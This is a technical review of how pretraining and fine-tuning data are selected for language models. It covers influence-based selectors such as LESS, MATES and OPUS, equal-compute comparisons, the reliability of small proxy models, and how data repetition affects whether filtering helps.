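Models trained on data with high estimated influence usually score one to a few percentage points higher than models trained on randomly selected data. Their lead is smaller over models trained on data chosen by filters that need less compute, and researchers rarely give those filters an equal compute budget.

To select data by estimated influence, a developer first chooses target examples that represent the skills the model should have. A program then estimates how much training on each candidate would lower the loss on those examples, and keeps the highest-scoring candidates. DsDm (Engstrom and colleagues, early 2024) applied this method to pretraining, using TRAK and a small model to score the whole pool once before the main training run.

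Selecting data by influence is difficult because influence depends on the model, which in turn depends on the data the program selects. The scores also go out of date as the model learns, and scoring each document separately ignores overlap between documents.

### LESS: matching gradients to a target skill

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, select fine-tuning data for a particular skill. They had a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, and between 9 and 285 target examples for each skill. Their method works as follows:

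1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each one. This is the warm-up.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient as the Adam optimiser would adjust it, and use a random projection to shrink it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Shrink the gradients of the target examples in the same way, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one exam subject.
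4. Score each candidate by how closely its gradient matches the target gradients in direction.
5. Train the final model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

The score of a candidate *z* is

$$\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(g_{ij},\ \Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch *i*, $g_{ij}$ is the average gradient for subtask *j* at that checkpoint, and $\Gamma_i(z)$ is the candidate's adjusted gradient. Taking the maximum over subtasks lets an example qualify by helping with only one of them. The cosine ignores the size of the gradients. A long answer's gradient is an average over many tokens and tends to be small, so multiplying the raw gradients would favour short answers. Xia and colleagues found that this produced much worse models.

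The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (a set of reasoning problems).

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Keyword search (BM25), 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR, 5% | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| Activation similarity, 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS, 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

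LESS beat the best low-compute method by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Across three models and three tests, it also beat training on the full pool in five of nine cases, including all three with Mistral 7B. Activation similarity did worse than random selection in these experiments, but Li and colleagues later found that a similar method chose better fine-tuning data than gradient-based selection on two of three datasets. The ranking of low-compute and gradient-based methods therefore seems to depend on the task and the implementation.

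The warm-up accounts for nearly all of the gain over random selection. The method averaged 49.3 over the three tests with the warm-up and 46.2 without it, while random selection averaged 46.0. The version without a warm-up also lacked Adam's running averages, so it used plain gradients. Warming up on the full pool raised the average to 50.5, but a developer who has already trained on the full pool has less reason to select from it.

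Step 2 took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. It computes gradients for the whole pool four times, which takes roughly as much compute as training on the pool for four epochs. LESS therefore doesn't save compute on a single run, but it produces a better model for the chosen skill, and a developer can reuse the stored gradients to select data for another skill in less than a minute.

### MATES: learning to predict influence

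Computing gradients for a whole pretraining pool takes too much compute to repeat as the model changes. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, measure influence on a small sample and train another model to predict it for the rest:

1. Train the main model on random data for 10,000 steps.
2. For each document in a sample, take one training step on that document and record how much the loss falls on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Undo the step before trying the next document.
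3. Fine-tune BERT-base, a small pretrained language model, to predict these results from the text.
4. Use it to score the pool, then draw 20% of the documents at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance.
5. Train the main model on the selection for 10,000 steps, then repeat from step 2.

At 1 billion parameters, each measurement in step 2 took about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. The 160,000 measurements for a whole run took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, compared with four days for the training itself.

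Yu and colleagues trained models on 25 billion tokens from C4 and averaged their accuracy over nine tests. Compute figures are in units of 10¹⁹ operations and include the compute used to select the data.

| Method | Accuracy, 410M | Compute, 410M | Accuracy, 1B | Compute, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 6.35 | 46.4 | 17.67 |
| DSIR | 44.3 | 6.35 | 46.3 | 17.67 |
| Removal of texts with similar meanings | 45.2 | 7.81 | 47.1 | 19.13 |
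| DsDm | 44.9 | 10.72 | 46.7 | 22.04 |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 26.35 | 46.9 | 37.67 |
| LESS | 44.6 | 246.35 | – | – |
| MATES | 45.8 | 8.11 | 47.5 | 19.97 |

MATES had the highest average at both sizes, and at 1 billion parameters it needed only 43% of the total compute to match random selection. But removing texts with similar meanings achieved more than half of MATES's gain over random selection, with less compute and no influence estimates. MATES led this method by 0.4 points at 1 billion parameters, which could be noise, because the finite number of test questions alone puts an uncertainty of nearly half a point on each average. The comparison also leaves out the small quality classifiers used for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu.

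LESS used almost 38 times as much compute for selection as for pretraining and barely beat random selection. It was designed for fine-tuning, where the pool of candidate data is much smaller.

Updating the predictions during training seems to help. Predictors trained once, on an early or late checkpoint, had a correlation below 0.5 with measured influence at other stages, while the updated predictor reached about 0.7. In one sample of 80,000 documents, a Wikipedia passage about American football fell from near the top after 20,000 training steps to about 23,000th after 30,000 steps. Some decline is expected even if influence doesn't change, because a document at the top of such a large sample probably owes part of its rank to chance.

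The choice of target had a modest effect. Targeting school science questions instead of LAMBADA raised accuracy on those questions but slightly lowered the overall average.

### Accounting for similar documents

MATES adds up individual scores, so two near-copies of a useful document count twice. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Group-MATES, which trains a predictor that adjusts each document's influence for its relationships with other documents. Comparing all possible groups would be impractical, so the method splits the pool into small clusters of related documents and selects from each cluster separately.

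The researchers tested it on three standard DCLM setups, with models of roughly 400 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Average performance on 22 tasks was 3.5–9.4% higher than with random selection, nearly double the gain from the best method that scores documents individually. These are relative gains, so a 9.4% gain would raise a score from 30 to 32.8. It also reached a given score with up to 1.75 times fewer tokens.

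### Learning the selector itself

BERT-base and the model behind QuRating's ratings both learned from large amounts of other text. A gain from either method could therefore come partly from that outside knowledge. Hao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BLISS*, avoid this by training the selector from scratch. They use a score model, which assigns a weight to each document, and a proxy model, which learns from the weighted documents:

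$$\min_{s}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(s)\big), \qquad \theta^*(s) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i P_i(s)\, L(z_i, \theta) + R(\theta)$$

Here *s* is the score model's parameters, $P_i(s)$ is the weight it gives document $z_i$, and $\theta^*(s)$ is the proxy model trained with those weights. *R* keeps the proxy's parameters small and its predictions close to those of the large model. If the proxy's validation loss is high, the program adjusts the score model to produce better weights. The exact adjustment involves an inverse Hessian, as in an influence function, and BLISS approximates it with three small gradient steps. The score model then rates the whole pool, and the large model trains on the top 20%.

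In tests on C4, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with BLISS matched one trained with MATES 1.7 times faster. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the data from that experiment did 1.4% better than one trained with MATES. Like MATES, BLISS alternates selection with rounds of 10,000 training steps. The large model's parameters stay fixed while the selector is being trained, so only the small models need the extra gradient calculations.

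Metagradient descent and DataRater, both from 2025, use metagradients, the kind of derivative that MAGIC computes, to learn which data to select. Metagradient descent adjusts the examples' weights with them and trains again. DataRater uses them to train a model that rates documents, including new ones. If each calculation takes three to five times the compute of a training run, as in MAGIC, repeating it is practical only for small models or short runs.

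### OPUS: selecting for the optimiser's next step

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, select data at every training step. Their method reads a small group of candidate passages, computes how the optimiser would change the model after training on each one, and picks a subset. The score of a candidate *z* is

$$\eta\, u_z \cdot g \;-\; \eta^2\, u_z \cdot G$$

where η is the learning rate, $u_z$ is the candidate's gradient after the optimiser has transformed it, *g* is the gradient on target text, and *G* is the sum of $u$ over the passages already selected. The second term lowers the score of a passage that would change the model in the same way as those passages. OPUS then draws passages at random in proportion to the exponential of their scores, which reduces its dependence on a noisy target gradient. Selection adds 4.7% to the compute, partly because OPUS scores only the first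 512 tokens of each passage.

The target text is the 30 million tokens in the pretraining pool that most resemble benchmark questions. OPUS therefore selects data specifically for the benchmarks researchers use to evaluate it, unlike a general filter such as the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb using the Muon optimiser. The second column of results leaves out WSC, a test of whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to.

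| Selection method | Average of ten tests | Average without WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| DCLM classifier | 40.60 | 41.05 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 40.74 | 41.00 |
| OPUS | 41.75 | 41.05 |
| Random, 60 billion tokens | 41.29 | 41.61 |

OPUS's lead over the classifiers comes almost entirely from WSC, where it scored 48.1% and the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 38.5%. Each WSC question has two possible answers, so both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. Without WSC, OPUS ties with the DCLM classifier, and both score lower than random selection with twice as many tokens. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that selecting at every step beats filtering the data once.

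OPUS did better in some other settings. On FineWeb-Edu, it selected from documents with middling quality scores and still matched or beat methods that used the highest-scoring ones. When Wang and colleagues continued training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on scientific text, 0.5 billion tokens selected by OPUS gave better results than all 3 billion.

### How far ahead should a selector look?

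OPUS estimates a passage's effect on the model produced by the current update. Deng and colleagues generalise this by estimating the effect *K* further steps ahead. The estimate covers only the current update when *K* = 0, and the rest of training when *K* equals the number of steps left. Estimating over the rest of training is impractical while the run is in progress, but a developer can approximate it by training once, estimating influence over the completed run, selecting data and training again from scratch.

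A longer horizon captures more of an example's later effects but also accumulates more error, especially at high learning rates. In a small image network, the best horizon *K* fell as the learning rate rose, from 25 at 0.0001 to 10 at 0.001 and 5 at 0.01.

Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu 3, a collection of instructions, keeping half of the examples. For selection during training, they drew eight examples at a time and kept the best four, with *K* = 2. The table shows perplexity on TyDiQA (lower is better).

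| Selection method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, in advance | 2.152 | 1.955 |
| AdamW-influence, in advance | 1.957 | 1.868 |
| Plain gradient-descent formula, during training | 2.029 | 1.810 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.886 | 1.764 |

Selecting during training with AdamW-influence gave the best results in both cases. With 80% of the examples kept, however, it led selection in advance by only 0.006 and 0.013, which is within the variation between runs. Selecting during training also avoids a second training run, so it would be preferable even if it only matched the quality of selection in advance. These experiments compare influence-based selectors only with each other, so they do not show that any of them beats random choice or a classifier.

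### When is scoring worth the compute?

A fair comparison gives every method the same total compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and computing a gradient for scoring takes about the same. For example, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and so does scoring a pool of 50 billion tokens with the gradients of a 200-million-parameter model. With the same total compute, a developer could skip the scoring and train on 20 billion random tokens. Selection is worthwhile only if training on the 10 billion selected tokens produces a better model than that.

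More generally, if scoring takes *s* times the compute of training, each selected token must be worth more than 1 + *s* random tokens. A cheap filter raises this threshold. Suppose its selected tokens are worth 1.5 random ones each and its own compute is negligible:

| Situation | Scoring compute as a share of training | Random tokens each selected token must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 100% | 2 |
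| Four runs share the same scores | 25% | 1.25 |
| The same scores select data for a 10-billion-parameter model | 10% | 1.1 |
| One run, compared with the cheap filter | 100% | 3 |

Influence selection can therefore be worthwhile when many runs share the scores, or when a small model selects data for a much larger one, provided the selected data also suits the larger model. The last row assumes the filter can find 20 billion equally good tokens. In a pool of 50 billion tokens, it might have to accept worse documents, which would lower the threshold.

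MATES easily beats random selection, even after counting the compute used to select the data. At 1 billion parameters, selection added 13% to the training compute, so each selected token had to be as useful as 1.13 random ones to break even. Its 43% figure suggests a much larger benefit. In the same experiments at 410 million parameters, LESS would have needed each selected token to be as useful as about 39 random ones.

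Selection can also be worthwhile when more training on the unselected data would not help. In fine-tuning for a narrow skill, the unselected data may be irrelevant or harmful. Mistral 7B scored 60.3 on TyDiQA when fine-tuned on the 5% of the pool that LESS chose and 57.7 when fine-tuned on the full pool, so more training on the full pool might not have closed the gap.

### Should attribution choose documents or explain them?

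Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should help developers find reusable rules for choosing data. Their starting point is that a document's past contribution differs from its future value, which they write as

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$$

The effect of a data change *a* on a measure *f* depends on the current model $\theta_t$, the data mixture *w* and the remaining training budget $B_t$. An introduction to fractions may have taught a model a lot of arithmetic, but the same model may now learn more from algebra that it couldn't have followed earlier. A method that gives more weight to whatever helped most in the past would select the fractions again.

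MATES and OPUS already deal with this by updating their scores. Matlin and colleagues also object that a ranking applies only to the run it was computed for. If researchers could explain why the top documents helped, for example because they spell out intermediate steps, they could train a classifier that needs little compute to find that property in other data. They would need to test the explanation, since the documents might also share a source or vocabulary that accounts for the benefit.

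They propose the following test:

1. Train a model with 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and estimate influence at ten checkpoints.
2. Look for a property that separates documents with high and low influence, and turn it into a classifier that doesn't need gradients.
3. Use the classifier to select 10 billion tokens from a separate pool of 20 billion, and train a new 1-billion-parameter model on them.
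4. Compare it with models whose data comes from perplexity filters, quality classifiers, similarity to the target or adjusted mixtures. Let these methods spend the compute used for attribution on more training tokens or on testing more mixtures.
5. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds, and test the models on new tasks that require the target skill.

The attribution-based classifier wins if it beats the best alternative by a statistically significant margin without noticeably harming other abilities. The researchers haven't run this test, but if the classifier failed it for two different target skills, that would refute their position at this scale.

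The outcome of an equal-compute comparison would depend heavily on how the compute is counted. Calculating gradients for every document at ten checkpoints takes about ten times the compute of training the first model. If that model has 410 million parameters, this is about four times the compute of the final training run, so the methods that need less compute would have a total budget equal to about five such runs. A classifier that developers could reuse for twenty runs might lose this comparison and still be worth building, because the compute used to build it would be spread across those runs.

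## Do data choices that win in small experiments still win at full scale?

Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would take too much compute, so developers first compare the candidates by training proxy models, which are small models used to predict which data will suit a larger one. These comparisons usually identify the better of two very different datasets. They are less reliable when the datasets are similar, and they can be badly wrong if the small run uses an unsuitable learning rate or repeats scarce text less often than the large run will.

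### Choosing a mixture with proxy models

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which different sources or topics appear in training. DoReMi, an early method from 2023, chooses these proportions by training one or two small models and adjusting the mixture as they learn. RegMix instead trains 512 small models, each on a fixed mixture, and learns to predict performance from the proportions. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, refined this second approach while developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their method works as follows:

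1. Divide the candidate pool into *m* domains, such as literature or software development.
2. Draw at least 3(*m* + 1) random mixtures and train a 30-million-parameter proxy on each.
3. Measure each proxy's loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks.
4. For each task *i*, fit a formula that predicts this loss from the list of proportions *p*:

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + e^{A_i \cdot p}$$

5. Find the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss, subject to a limit on repetition and a penalty for moving far from the domains' natural proportions.

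Here $c_i$ is a constant, and $A_i$ contains one number for each domain. With 24 domains, the method needs 75 proxies, each trained on 3 billion tokens. Training all 75 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 7% of the compute for training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

The limit in step 5 prevents the method from choosing mixtures that the available data can't supply. If the available code amounts to 5% of the tokens a run needs, a mixture with 40% code would use all of that code eight times. Chen and colleagues usually allow four uses, which would cap code at 20%.

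The penalty corrects for errors in the predictions. Without it, the program found mixtures with a lower predicted loss, but 1-billion-parameter models trained on those mixtures did worse. A search for the lowest predicted loss tends to find mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates.

Proxies can also be too small. Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for proxies with 30 million parameters but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. RegMix recommends 1 million, but Chen and colleagues found that the model in its public code has closer to 15 million parameters, which they consider large enough.

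Developers also keep adding and revising data during a project, which normally requires a new search for the best mixture. Olmix can keep the relative proportions of the unaffected domains and recalculate only the rest. Over five revisions, this took 74% fewer proxy runs than repeating the full search and kept 95% of the improvement. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture found this way matched one trained on the natural proportions in a third as many steps.

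Transfer can also work between larger models. In *MergeMix* (2026), a data mixture chosen using an 8-billion-parameter model gave a 16-billion-parameter model better results than a hand-tuned mixture. The chosen mixture may still not be the best one for the larger model.

### How often do small runs pick the right dataset?

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The datasets included C4, DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu and variants with different filters or mixtures. For each pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

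Comparing datasets by the results of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Each small model took roughly 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, because it had fewer parameters and trained on proportionally fewer tokens (100 per parameter at both sizes). The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. The errors were probably mostly in pairs with similar results. A developer choosing among a few strong candidates would therefore probably be right less than 80% of the time, though a wrong choice would also do less harm.

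Some of these errors come from chance. For some datasets, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. Two datasets whose models differ in accuracy by less than that are hard to rank at any model size.

The main alternative to comparing datasets at a single small model size is to train models of several small sizes on each dataset, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to the large model. In principle, this can predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a single-size comparison can't. But none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried gave better decisions than single-size comparisons for the same compute.

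Predictability also depends on the test. Small models predicted the ranking of datasets on ARC-Easy with 100,000 times less compute than the large run, while the ranking on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed unpredictable until the models were almost full size. On hard tests, two small models trained on different datasets may both get every programming problem wrong, but one may still give the correct solutions a higher probability. Using this probability instead of accuracy to choose between datasets raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80% on two programming benchmarks, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

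In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained models on ten datasets and measured their losses on six kinds of text. Losses from 57-million-parameter models generally correlated strongly with those from 760-million-parameter models, which used 175 times more compute. The correlation could be high even on tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable predictors on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The ten training datasets differed widely, with six each drawn from a single source such as Wikipedia, and differences that large are easier to detect than a change in a filter's threshold.

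Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to select individual documents with DsDm, the influence-based method. Every proxy they tried, down to 125 million parameters, produced a better selection for the 760-million-parameter model than random choice did, but the improvement shrank once the proxy used only a quarter of the larger model's training compute. A small model can therefore work well for ranking whole datasets but less well for selecting individual documents.

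The results for influence estimates on images were more encouraging. On ImageNet, computing the estimates with networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. The small networks were therefore nearly as informative as the large one, but even 0.21 is a low score, so the result doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

For fine-tuning, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same selections. In *AutoData* (2026), pretraining selections found with a small proxy gave a lower validation loss than human-designed filters for models of up to 20 layers. At 24 layers, the selections only matched the validation loss of the dataset without further selection, although they still gave higher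 benchmark scores.

### A small change in learning rate can reverse a ranking

Researchers usually compare datasets by training a small proxy model on each, with the same settings every time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can be misleading, because developers tune the final model's settings to suit its data. The best dataset is therefore the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning.

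At one common learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model performed better when trained on the DCLM dataset than on a variant with stricter removal of repeated text. At a slightly higher rate, the ranking reversed in both validation loss and average benchmark accuracy.

A simplified calculation for one training step shows how this can happen. If the step uses training loss ℓ and learning rate η, the validation loss changes by approximately

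$$-\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^\top H\, \nabla \ell$$

where *H* is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that suits the validation text. The second is a correction for curvature, which usually makes a long step less useful than the slope alone suggests. Dividing the learning rate by 10 makes the first term 10 times smaller and the second 100 times smaller, so at very low rates only the first one matters.

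Suppose dataset A has a gradient product of 1 and a curvature factor $\nabla \ell^\top H \nabla \ell$ of 1,000, while dataset B has 0.9 and 200. One step then lowers the validation loss by these amounts:

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000095 | 0.000089 | A |
| 0.0003 | 0.000255 | 0.000261 | B |

A's gradient suits the validation text better, but its steps run into more curvature, and at the higher rate that outweighs the advantage.

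Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile, three web datasets, six settings of a perplexity filter and four versions of DCLM with different limits on repeated text. They tuned the large models' settings separately for each recipe. Lowering the proxy's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the correlation between the recipe rankings from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to above 0.95.

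Three other comparisons, with GPT-2 Large as the target, gave similar results. Correlations were below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. If a developer trains only the few top-ranked recipes at full scale, choosing them with standard proxies could raise the final loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best recipe. The gap was close to zero when the proxies used very low learning rates.

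The one-step formula doesn't explain why the ranking of datasets at a very low learning rate should match the ranking after full training with tuned settings. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result for random-feature models, simple networks in which only the last layer is trained, but the evidence for language models is experimental.

At a very low learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the network's representations of the training data and the validation text are. The main validation text came from the Pile, as did ten of the 23 recipes, so part of the high correlation may arise because Pile data is easy to distinguish from other data. The lower rate did improve rankings on nearly all the other measures too. But every run used each document only once, and no target model had more than about 1 billion parameters.

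### Some data suits only some model sizes

The best data may depend on the size of the model, in which case a better learning rate can't make a small proxy model's results reliable. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, concludes that the ranking of mixtures can change with model size and the amount of training data. Some newer methods, such as ADMIRE, therefore include model size in the formula that predicts a mixture's performance.

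*The Magic Correlations* (2026) shows that results from small models can predict which dataset is better for larger models on one skill but not on another. It compares FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, which has no filter for educational value. On science questions, FineWeb-Edu raised the accuracy of 240-million-parameter models by 2.1 percentage points and that of 1-billion-parameter models by 2.5. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the smaller models' accuracy by 5.0 points but lowered the larger models' by 4.4.

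Fine-tuning for reasoning has a similar problem. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compares worked solutions that a language model assigns a high likelihood with ones it assigns a low likelihood. During the first epoch, the high-likelihood solutions gave better results on almost all datasets for student models of every size from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With longer training, the low-likelihood solutions became more valuable for the larger models but not for the small ones. After training on low-likelihood solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly repeated the question and then gave a wrong answer.

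A short test on a small model would therefore select the likely solutions, even for a large model that will train long enough to learn more from the unlikely ones. Here, the small model's size and its short training both bias the choice toward likely solutions.

### When good text runs out

Small experiments are also misleading when good data is scarce. A short run can train on just the best text without repeating any, but a long run may run out. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, which contains 3.8 trillion, the model will see each document about four times. The unfiltered pool contains 240 trillion tokens, so the same run would cover a sixteenth of it. The table shows the number of epochs for different training lengths. The middle dataset is DCLM's text before the quality classifier is applied.

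| Training tokens | DCLM-Baseline (3.8 trillion) | Before the classifier (20 trillion) | Unfiltered pool (240 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 3.9 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 60 trillion | 16 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 240 trillion | 63 | 12 | 1 |

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard result from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). For a fixed amount of compute, training on the same data for up to about four epochs works as well as training on new data. After that, each repetition adds less, and performance eventually stops improving. A 15-trillion-token run on DCLM-Baseline is therefore close to this four-epoch limit, and a 60-trillion-token run is far beyond it.

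Developers can repeat scarce text more times when it makes up only part of a mixture. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they can repeat it 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plenty of general text.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the best filter depends on how often training repeats the data. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. The popular LAION filter kept the best 10%. After 128 million training samples, the model had seen each kept pair ten times, and filtering gave better results than using the whole pool, by an average of 7.5 percentage points over 18 tests. After about 450 million samples, or roughly 35 repeats of each kept pair, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

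Their explanation is that data loses value with repetition. They model the error after *n* samples as $an^b + d$, where a more negative *b* means that the error falls faster. On a sample's (*k* + 1)th appearance, *b* becomes

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. Suppose good pairs start at *b* = −0.20 with τ = 4, and poor pairs start at −0.12. On its third appearance, a good pair has a *b* of −0.14 and is still more useful than a new poor pair. On its fourth, it has −0.119 and is slightly less useful. The best filter therefore becomes looser as the training budget grows. In the experiments, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best for 32 million samples, but less strict filters won at 640 million.

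Mohri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Fang and colleagues, who repeated high-quality text until it matched the size of a loosely filtered dataset. At lower compute, training on the repeated text could produce better models than training on the loosely filtered dataset.

### Matching repetition in small experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested how much repetition distorts the choice of a data mixture. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of textbooks and plans a run of 16 billion tokens, 10% of them from textbooks. The full run will use each textbook 16 times. A trial run of 1 billion tokens with the same mixture will use each one only once, so it will overstate the benefit of a large share of textbooks.

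The solution is to shrink the textbooks along with the run. If the target run has *T* tokens, a share *h* of them comes from a scarce source with *n* tokens, and the trial uses a fraction 1/*S* of everything, the number of repetitions is

$$\frac{(T/S) \times h}{n/S} = \frac{T h}{n}$$

which is the same as in the full run. In the example, the trial would use only 6.25 million tokens of textbooks and repeat them 16 times.

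The researchers mixed web text from FineWeb with either WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, or medical abstracts from PubMed. The two scarce sources, WikiText and PubMed, had about 120 million tokens each. The researchers compared the best mixture for the full run with the best mixture for a run on a sixteenth as many tokens. The table shows the difference in the share of web text, so an error of 0.85 could mean choosing 10% web text when 95% is best.

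| Model size | WikiText, ordinary trial | WikiText, matched repetition | PubMed, ordinary trial | PubMed, matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Matching the repetition greatly reduced the error for every model except the smallest, whose error increased. Running ordinary trials at several lengths and extrapolating the trend could also make them accurate. But using all four shorter lengths took 94% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tested, which leaves little reason to run trials. The results apply only to loss on the scarce kind of text, because the validation set excluded web text.

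These experiments varied the length of training but not the model size. Even when repetitions are matched, the best choice for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss when it saw text derived from Wikipedia 36 times than when it saw it 24 times. For an 80-million-parameter model, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

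*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) offers a reason why repetition might harm larger models more. Two texts with the same meaning, such as an article and its translation, produce more similar gradients in larger models than in smaller ones, where the similarity depends more on shared words. A dataset can therefore contain more texts that act as duplicates for a large model than for a small one. Limiting the number of unique documents made small models only slightly worse, but the harm grew rapidly with model size.

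### Is filtering still useful with enough compute?

Goyal and colleagues found a point at which an unfiltered set of images and captions beat a filtered one. Mohri and colleagues asked whether the same could happen with language models and all of Common Crawl. They compared datasets by the lowest loss each could give, whatever the cost:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\ \ell(D, M, N)$$

Here *D* is the dataset, *M* is the number of model parameters and *N* is the length of training. Training on the whole crawl would have been impossible, so the experiment compared the random sample of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions.

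| Dataset | Approximate tokens | Epochs in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered sample | 670 million | 15 |
| Stop-word filter | 338 million | 30 |
| Repetition filter | 304 million | 33 |
| English filter | 189 million | 53 |
| All rules (RefinedWeb) | 87 million | 115 |
| Full pipeline (DCLM-Baseline) | 14 million | 711 |

They trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, with separate runs for different training lengths. They adjusted weight decay for each run to make repetition less harmful. Their main measure was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic dataset Cosmopedia. All three contain cleaner text than the crawl, so the unfiltered sample did not gain an advantage by resembling the test data.

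For models with at least 330 million parameters, unfiltered text beat all five filtered versions after enough training. The crossover came earlier in larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37. At 15 million parameters, unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filtered versions.

At low compute, however, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. The experiment therefore supports ordinary filtering for small compute budgets. Unfiltered text does better only once a model trained on filtered text has seen that text many times.

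Fourteen million tokens may be too few to test the full DCLM pipeline fairly. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, seven times the normal share. The unfiltered sample still won with a large enough model and enough training.

### Why might a large model tolerate poor text?

The researchers also added deliberately bad text. One kind was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and the other was additional web documents with their words shuffled. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

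Both kinds of junk harmed the smallest model, but the damage shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the mixtures with shuffled text beat the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception, which had eight times as much shuffled text, had not caught up after 100 billion tokens but was still improving.

Shuffled text can be useful because it still shows which words occur together. If a shuffled sentence contains "capital", "France" and "Paris", a model can learn that these words are related. Random strings contain no such information, and they usually made the model slightly worse. However, the gap shrank with size, and adding 20% random text brought a small improvement. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the random text may discourage memorisation.

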